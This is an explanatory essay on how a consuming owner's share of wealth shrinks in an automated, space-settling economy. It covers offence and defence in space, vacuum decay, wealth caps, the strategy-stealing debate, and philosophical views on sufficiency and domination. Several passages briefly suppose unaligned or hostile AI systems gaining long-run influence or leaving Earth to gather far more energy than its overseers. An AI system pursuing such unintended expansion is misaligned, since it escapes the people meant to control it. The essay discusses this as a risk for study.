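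He calls these rivals "locusts", a word he came to regret during the talk. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Someone who wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would agree with other owners not to do this, because it leaves less material for paperclips. Locusts have no reason to agree, because they want to consume resources quickly, so threatening to burn a galaxy before they can take it is unlikely to deter them. If attacking took few resources, they would also be happy to keep building weapons forever, and everyone else would have to keep up.

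Unlike a locust, an owner who reinvests in order to consume later has reason to stop fighting once a war would lose them more than they could gain. An owner who values growth itself is more like a locust, as is one who died and left AI systems with orders to expand forever. Carlsmith concedes that he chose the locust example to be as hard to bargain with as possible, and that there may be no real competitors like it. But he thinks competition favours people who come to value growth for its own sake.

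One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought space combat was about 80% likely to favour defence, and so expected that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value. The 80% is a personal judgement, not a calculated figure. The commenter reasoned that whoever arrives first can protect distant resources by using a small fraction of them, while attackers have to send everything a long way. But the commenter also said that the most efficient structures may be too big to dodge attacks. Owners would then have to give up those structures to be safe, and defence would take far more resources than a comparison of weapons alone would imply.

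Another commenter pointed out that strong defences would protect cruel governments too. If settlers in one galaxy mistreated the people there, nobody outside could rescue them.

### Could one owner destroy everything?

Defence that takes few resources would be little use if somebody could start a chain reaction that destroyed every galaxy it reached. The best-known candidate is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, much as a ball can rest in a dip partway down a hill. If something pushed a tiny region out of the dip, that region would release enough energy to push its surroundings out too. The resulting bubble would grow at almost the speed of light, so it would give almost no warning, and it would destroy everything inside it.

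Nobody knows whether this is possible. *Vacuum Decay* reports a survey of 20 physicists, who on average gave a 46% chance that space is in such a state. Assuming it is, they gave an average chance of 19% that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay. Multiplying the two averages gives about 9%, but the physicists disagreed sharply. On the second question, 11 of the 20 answered zero and five answered 90% or more. Only 19% of the physicists who received the survey replied.

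*Destroying the universe* (2026) estimates a 25% chance that a very advanced civilisation could deliberately destroy the universe. One route would take less than a kilojoule of energy, about what a small electric heater uses in a second, but somebody would have to pack an enormous number of Higgs particles into a tiny space in exactly the right pattern. The post considers this very unlikely with only the resources of the solar system. The commenter who favoured defence thought something like vacuum decay was about 40% likely to be possible.

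An owner who could trigger it could deter rivals whatever the owner's share of wealth, at least if those rivals wanted to survive. But it would be dangerous for many owners to have this ability. If each of the ninety-one owners had a 0.1% chance per century of triggering it, by accident or on purpose, the chance that at least one would do so within a thousand years would be about 60%.

*What to do in a vulnerable universe* discusses limiting how much anyone in space may own, so that nobody has enough to cause such a disaster. This would restrain the richest first. If the limit were 117 units, the amount each of the ninety reinvesting owners has in year 50, the consuming owner would catch up with them about 33 years later. But somebody would have to inspect everyone's property and be strong enough to enforce the limit, and the consuming owner might have little influence over who that was.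 The limit would also be useless if triggering the disaster required skill and hardly any energy.

### Inside one solar system

Before anyone holds a distant galaxy, all the owners live around the same star, where the defender's advantages are much smaller. Wiblin points out that greater distance makes defence easier, and Millidge expects attack and defence to be much more evenly matched between neighbouring solar systems than between galaxies. The table applies the same calculations to shorter distances and assumes that projectiles reach full speed at launch.

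| Distance to the attacker | Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | Warning of a projectile at 90% of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | 5 million years | 278,000 years |
| The nearest star | 8.5 years | 6 months |
| From the Sun to Neptune | 8 hours | 28 minutes |
| From the Sun to the Earth | 17 minutes | 55 seconds |

A habitat that changes its speed by one metre a second will, after 17 minutes, be only about a kilometre from where it would otherwise have been, so a wide beam would still hit it. Solar collectors on regular orbits are even easier to hit, and an estate on Earth can't move at all.

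Equipment built for peaceful purposes could do the damage. Centauri Dreams' *Beamed Propulsion and Planetary Security* (2024) describes calculations by the researcher Hibberd of how far from Earth large space lasers that could push spacecraft would have to be to be harmless. He allows at most 100 watts per square metre to reach the Earth, about 7% of the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere. If the consuming owner had 0.41% of the Sun's output in year 50 and could aim all of it at the Earth, the beam would be about 120 million times that limit across the whole side facing it.

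A small owner could therefore threaten terrible retaliation, as France does with its submarines, perhaps from weapons hidden on cold, dark objects far from the Sun. But, as with submarines, much richer rivals might find and destroy the weapons first. Wiblin expects people could put backups of civilisation on random orbits around the solar system within a thousand years. The consuming owner can't wait that long, because their share of wealth falls to about 0.015% by year 100.

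*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* warns that AI systems serving governments, companies or police forces might stay on Earth because the people in charge oppose settling space or have no mandate for it. A hostile AI that did leave could eventually collect far more energy than the Earth receives. A commenter on the post replied that someone on Earth might wreck a giant space laser with a single projectile, at a tiny fraction of the laser's cost. That would favour the side on Earth at first, but not after its rivals had spread out and gained much more energy.

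An owner who stays near home while others expand could therefore be unable to claim distant galaxies later. Rivals could destroy the owner's ships before launch, or follow them to the same galaxy and attack while the colony was still small. If a new colony needs about 40 years to put its resources to use, as Armstrong and Sandberg estimated, an owner who arrives a decade before a much richer rival might still be unable to hold the galaxy.

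## What does a consuming owner lose when the share falls?

Whether a consuming owner should mind having 0.41% of the world instead of 10% depends on what they want their wealth for. If they never wanted to own a galaxy, for example, they lose nothing by being unable to own one.

A preference is satiable if more resources soon stop helping to satisfy it, as with the wish for a warm house and good food. Other wants can always be satisfied further, but each extra unit of spending adds less. Economists usually describe these with a logarithm, so every doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, whether from 1 unit to 2 or from 50 to 100. Still other wants are satisfied in proportion to the resources spent on them. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible to exist, or as much of the world as possible to follow one religion, can get roughly twice as much of what they want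 with twice the resources.

The table compares these wants for an owner who spends 7% of wealth a year. For the satiable want, comfort as a fraction of its maximum is 1 − e^(−spending), so an owner who spends 0.7 units has about half the maximum comfort.

| | Year 0 | Year 50, after consuming throughout | Year 50, after reinvesting everything until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth (units) | 10 | 43.8 | 1,174 |
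| Satiable want: comfort | 50% | 95% | practically 100% |
| Logarithmic want: gain since year 0 | 0 | 1.48 | 4.77 |
| Proportional want: share of the world | 10% | 0.41% | 10% |

An owner whose wants can be fully satisfied would have gained about five percentage points of comfort by keeping the 10% share. For an owner who values wealth logarithmically, being 4.4 times richer is worth slightly more than two doublings, and other people's wealth doesn't enter the formula. But an owner who wants as much of the world as possible to go a certain way gets only 1/24 as much of it as they would have by keeping their share.

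The last column leaves out the fifty years of living on nothing. Suppose an owner with logarithmic preferences discounts the future, meaning that a benefit counts for less the later it comes. They do best when

next year's spending / this year's spending = (1 + return) / (1 + discount rate)

With a 10% return and a discount rate of 6.8%, the growth factor is 1.10 / 1.068 = 1.03, which matches the consuming owner's 3% growth. If the owner does discount at 6.8%, their falling share is part of the best plan they could have made. An owner who discounts at 1% would start by spending about 0.11 units a year instead of 0.7, would spend less than the consuming owner for the first thirty-three years, and would hold 6.3% of the world's wealth in year 50.

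The 24-fold loss assumes that nobody else wants the same thing. If half of the reinvesting owners share the consuming owner's religion, about half the world's wealth supports that religion whether or not the consuming owner saves. The loss is also only relative to what saving would have achieved. The consuming owner can still pay for 4.4 times as many happy lives in year 50 as in year 0. But once people have claimed all available resources, total wealth stops growing, and the number of lives an owner can support depends on their share at that point.

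An owner who wants to prevent something is in a worse position. If they want no animals to be mistreated anywhere, they can prevent mistreatment on their own estate, but the resources that other people could use to mistreat animals have grown from 90 units to 10,565.

### Caring less about the long term

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers whether people could keep their influence when competing with unaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that whatever strategy such a system uses to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an equivalent one to get about as much influence.

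But people also care about the present, so Christiano suggests looking only at the part of everyone's preferences that concerns the long term. People who care less than average about the long term contribute less to that part. He grants that this may give unaligned AI a "one-time advantage" in shaping the long-term future, but thinks the basic dynamics stay the same.

The reasoning also applies to owners whose AI systems are all faithful. Suppose the consuming owner puts one of their ten units into a fund for the distant future in year 0, perhaps to keep a claim on space. The others have 90 units meant for the long term, so the consuming owner has 1 of the 91 units, or 1.1%. That percentage never falls if they leave the fund alone, so the loss happens only once.

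Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, replied that this was "too glib". People who thought their values through might wish they had put much more weight on the long term. If so, they could lose much of the universe's potential value even if unaligned AI gained only a one-time advantage. Dai saw this as one example of a wider problem. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and an AI that defers to its user will go along with them. He thought serving people's short-term preferences was fundamentally in tension with competing successfully over the long term.

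Christiano answered that he too worried about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to spoil it. He was particularly concerned that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, which would be worse than dropping out of the competition. On deference, he said that a typical short-term preference, in his sense, was to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want".

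Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. Christiano explained that he meant what people would prefer on reflection, and that an AI that understands humans well should usually judge correctly how much deference they would want. Another participant, riceissa, was still puzzled. People who reflect come to disagree with their former selves about many things, so an AI that serves the preferences they would have on reflection will often displease them now.

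They didn't settle this, and the answer affects what "faithful" means. If an owner tells an AI to sell shares to pay for a holiday, the AI could obey, or first ask whether the owner would regret it in fifty years.

Trammell and Patel think that in a fully automated economy, neither a person who splurges nor their heirs could ever really recover. If the consuming owner starts reinvesting everything in year 50, their share stays at 0.41% forever. Trammell and Patel also expect large investors to earn higher returns, because some of the fastest-growing companies don't sell shares to the public. If the consuming owner earned 9.5% while the others earned 10%, the consuming owner's share would halve about every 150 years even though they reinvest everything. An owner who is unsure what they will care about later therefore has a reason to save something early, even if they don't care about the distant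 future now.

### A moon in someone else's galaxy

In Silicon Valley, some people worry that they have only a few years left to get rich before AI fixes everyone's position for good. The blogger Scott Alexander makes fun of them in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He expects either annihilation or plenty for everyone, and thinks a few oligarchs capture everything in only a small share of possible futures. Even then, he writes, Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so the worst that could happen to his readers is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He would rather his readers try to do something future historians will admire.

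In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander writes that if the economy grows a hundredfold, someone with $25,000 in the stock market will have $2.5 million. Charity and government would then need to redistribute only 1% of wealth to keep people without savings as well off as they are today, or 0.0001% if the economy grows a millionfold. Americans now redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Alexander thinks that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune before that growth would bring little more than pride, since people might resent a slightly richer neighbour.

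The running example supports his point about comfort. The consuming owner's 0.41% share of total wealth in year 50 is worth as much as 44% of all wealth in year 0.

How much a tiny share provides also depends on how many resources people can reach. *If stars were given out today* calculates how many stars each person would get if people divided them in proportion to net worth. If they divided all the stars that humanity could ever affect, even people with less than $10,000 would get so many that it is hard to imagine them wanting more. If they divided only the stars in the Milky Way, people in this group, who make up nearly 40% of the world's population, would get an average of 0.16 stars each, while people with more than $1 million would get 400.

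*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that people would compete for years of life rather than mansions. It responds to a scenario in which people can trade their claims on space, and those who were rich before advanced AI end up owning most of it. A bigger mansion soon stops making life better, but staying alive uses energy every year, so a thousand galaxies could keep someone alive about a thousand times as long as one. By this reasoning, an owner whose share falls from 10% to 0.41% has their longest possible life cut by a factor of about 24.

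The owner might not mind the loss today. At a discount rate of 6.8%, a year of life a century from now is worth 0.14% as much as a year now, so they would give up very little for extra years in the distant future. The same owner, still alive when the energy runs out, would presumably feel differently. Wei Dai's worry about reflection therefore applies even to an entirely selfish owner.

The post suggests banning people from selling their portion of space, to protect them from such choices. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received shares of state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. An owner who discounts the future heavily would probably sell galaxies cheaply too.

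Other critics were more concerned about who would decide what people get. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that workers today can refuse an offer that is too low. They argued that once nobody needs their work, politics alone would determine their income, and a government could halve the payments of people whose opinions it disliked. One commenter asked what would happen if Amodei broke his pledge. Another answered that 236 billionaires had promised to give away at least half their wealth, and that one sufficiently generous person would be enough.

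Another reply was that generous billionaires might be unable to protect what they gave, because giving would put them at a disadvantage against ruthless ones. In the running example, a donor who spends 7% of their wealth a year on moons for other people loses share as fast as an owner who spends it on houses and holidays.

Alexander takes coups, oligarchy and gradual disempowerment seriously. But he sees them as dangers to democracy and freedom, and thinks they have little to do with whether any particular reader will be poor.

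### Having enough, having less, and living by permission

Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) offers a philosophical defence of being content with a small share. He argued that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and that if everyone did, it wouldn't matter whether some had more than others. Suppose ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, and there are forty units. If they share equally, each gets four and all ten die, but an unequal division can save eight. Frankfurt also thought that people who measure themselves against others lose sight of what they themselves care about.

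By "enough", Frankfurt meant that a person has no good reason to be dissatisfied with what they have, even if more would be useful. An owner with proportional wants may never reach that point. His view also seems to allow too much unfairness between people who all have enough, such as a law giving every unclaimed galaxy to the richest person alive. Frankfurt accepted that equality could be useful as a means to other things, so an owner who agreed with him would still have reason to protect their share if losing it threatened what they already had.

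Critics of equality often complain that it can recommend "levelling down", which means taking from the rich without giving anything to the poor. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006) points out that with positional goods, levelling down can make the poor better off in absolute terms. Suppose the consuming owner spends 1 unit on a lawsuit, a rival spends 9, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The owner has a 10% chance of winning. If the court limits both sides to 1 unit, the owner's chance rises to 50%, although nobody has given the owner anything.

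Levelling down can also do damage. If the rival's lawyers were helping the court find the truth, the limit may lead to worse judgments, just as closing the best medical schools would make competition for jobs fairer but leave everyone with worse doctors. Levelling down also doesn't help with goods that aren't positional, since shrinking a neighbour's moon doesn't make one's own any better. Frankfurt could accept all of this. He denied that having less than others is bad in itself, whereas Brighouse and Swift show how it can make a person's own holdings worth less to them.

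Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them, because somebody else has the power to interfere at will. He called this domination. A slave with a kind master may do as they like all day, but only by permission, and they have reason to flatter the master and avoid annoying him. Someone on a moon that Amodei gave them and could take back at will would be in a similar position, even if the moon were pleasant.

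Matthew Kramer, another political philosopher, replied with the example of a gentle giant who could rule his neighbours but hates the idea and goes off to live alone. It seems odd to call the neighbours unfree when the giant will almost certainly leave them in peace. For Kramer, the likelihood of interference matters. Also, enough people acting together could overpower anyone, so nobody could ever be free if the mere ability to interfere were domination.

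Pettit's remedy is laws that force the powerful to respect people's interests, and that people can contest when the powerful don't. The practical question for a consuming owner is whether they could still contest the laws with 0.41% of all wealth. Suppose the reinvesting owners gained complete control of the courts and the legislature but left the owner's estate alone. By Kramer's reasoning, the owner's loss of freedom is only as large as the chance that the others change their minds. By Pettit's reasoning, the owner lost their freedom when the others gained control, even if nobody ever touches the estate.

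Trammell and Patel suggest a way for people to avoid depending on goodwill. They think "real power" may come either from being necessary for production or from being able to cause destruction, and many people could have the second kind even if machines did all the work. Ideally, people would have enough of it to demand a say in the laws but not enough to devastate the world. They compare this with physical fitness. People used to get fit by working, and now that most don't, they go to the gym. It may be hard to find a form of destructive power strong enough to make a very rich owner listen but safe to give to everybody.

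### Who shapes the future?

Trammell makes a similar distinction between wants in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He thinks people would eventually tire of more cars, clothes and meals, however good these were. But he lists several things that some people might never have enough of, including philanthropy, years of life, research into new products, and changes to the brain that would let it feel more wellbeing. An owner who is easily satisfied in year 0 may therefore become much harder to satisfy once they can buy extra years of life or these changes to the brain.

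He says people care whether nearly all income goes to owners of capital mainly because of what this could mean for how concentrated influence over the future becomes and how much inheritance matters. He and Patel expect this influence to go to those who start out richest, are most patient, take the amount of risk that maximises long-run growth, and bind themselves and their heirs to carry on in the same way.

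Easily satisfied people also do badly by these standards because of how they invest. If they already have what they want, they have little reason to take risks for more, and safer investments usually earn less. If the consuming owner held safe assets earning 8% a year and still spent 7% of their wealth each year, they would have 16 units in year 50, or 0.16% of the world's wealth.

One of Trammell and Patel's proposals, which would affect savers most, is that governments could require individuals to spend a minimum share of their assets each year. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5%. With a 5% minimum for individuals, the reinvesting owners' wealth would grow at 5% a year instead of 10%, and the consuming owner would have about 4% of the world in year 50. A 7% minimum would keep the consuming owner's share at 10%. However, the 5% rule would leave the world with about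 1,080 units in year 50 instead of 10,609. An owner who wants as many happy lives as possible would probably consider that loss far too large, unless they thought the other owners would use their wealth badly.

### Can comfort last without influence?

An owner who cares only about comfort can ignore their share if the things that protect comfort are also threshold goods. Suppose a comfortable life costs 0.5 units a year, and protecting it through lawyers, security and a say in the laws costs another 0.05. The consuming owner's budget of 0.7 units covers both in year 0. If neither cost changes, by year 50 the owner can spend more than five times what they need.

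If the cost of protection instead rises as fast as total wealth, it reaches 5.3 units a year by year 50, while the owner's whole budget is 3.1. The money runs short in year 38, when the owner is three times as rich as at the start and a comfortable life still costs only 0.5 units.

Trammell's essay helps explain which costs might rise like this. He calls positional goods such as weapons, hacking, legal services and marketing "contest goods". Legal services will take up a shrinking part of everyone's budget if extra spending on lawsuits soon adds little, but military spending could keep taking up a larger part if larger armies make outcomes depend less on luck.

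The owner needs several kinds of protection, and one often can't replace another. Winning in court is little use if nobody enforces the judgment, and strong defences don't stop a tax that other people have voted for, as British landowners found.

An owner with logarithmic preferences can also lose a lot, even though they don't value their share in itself. Fifty years of growth makes them 4.4 times as rich, which raises their utility by 1.48. Falling to a hundredth of their year 0 spending would lower it by 4.61 from its year 0 level. If their falling share brings a 24% chance of that collapse, the risk cancels the whole benefit of the growth.

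Owners who want different things could make a bargain. The consuming owner could give up all claims to distant galaxies, which they hardly value, in return for the reinvesting owners guaranteeing the estate and paying 3.1 units a year. In year 50, the payment would be about 0.03% of the reinvesting owners' wealth. Both sides would get more of what they want, as long as the reinvesting owners keep their promise.

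There are reasons to doubt that others would keep respecting the owner's property. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, says their argument depends on an unstated assumption that people will respect property claims forever and "at unlimited scale". An owner who wants only an estate needs a much weaker assumption, because respecting a small claim takes little from anyone else. But *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property always depends on somebody's power to defend it, and gives the example of the Aztecs, who were very rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish who took their gold. Most of that post concerns AI systems with goals of their own, which the running example leaves out, but the Aztec case is still relevant because it involves only humans.

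In the comments, Alexander defended the survival of property as one possibility among many. He thinks that if AI systems follow the instructions companies publish for them, today's institutions could gradually develop into future ones, partly because the people in charge are rich and want to preserve the existing order. That would protect a small owner only as long as the rich believed that taking small estates would put their own property at risk.

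The consuming owner could make the bargain safer by leasing the galaxies instead of giving them up, so that the others would lose them if they stopped paying. This would work only if the owner, or a court that the others still obey, could take the galaxies back.
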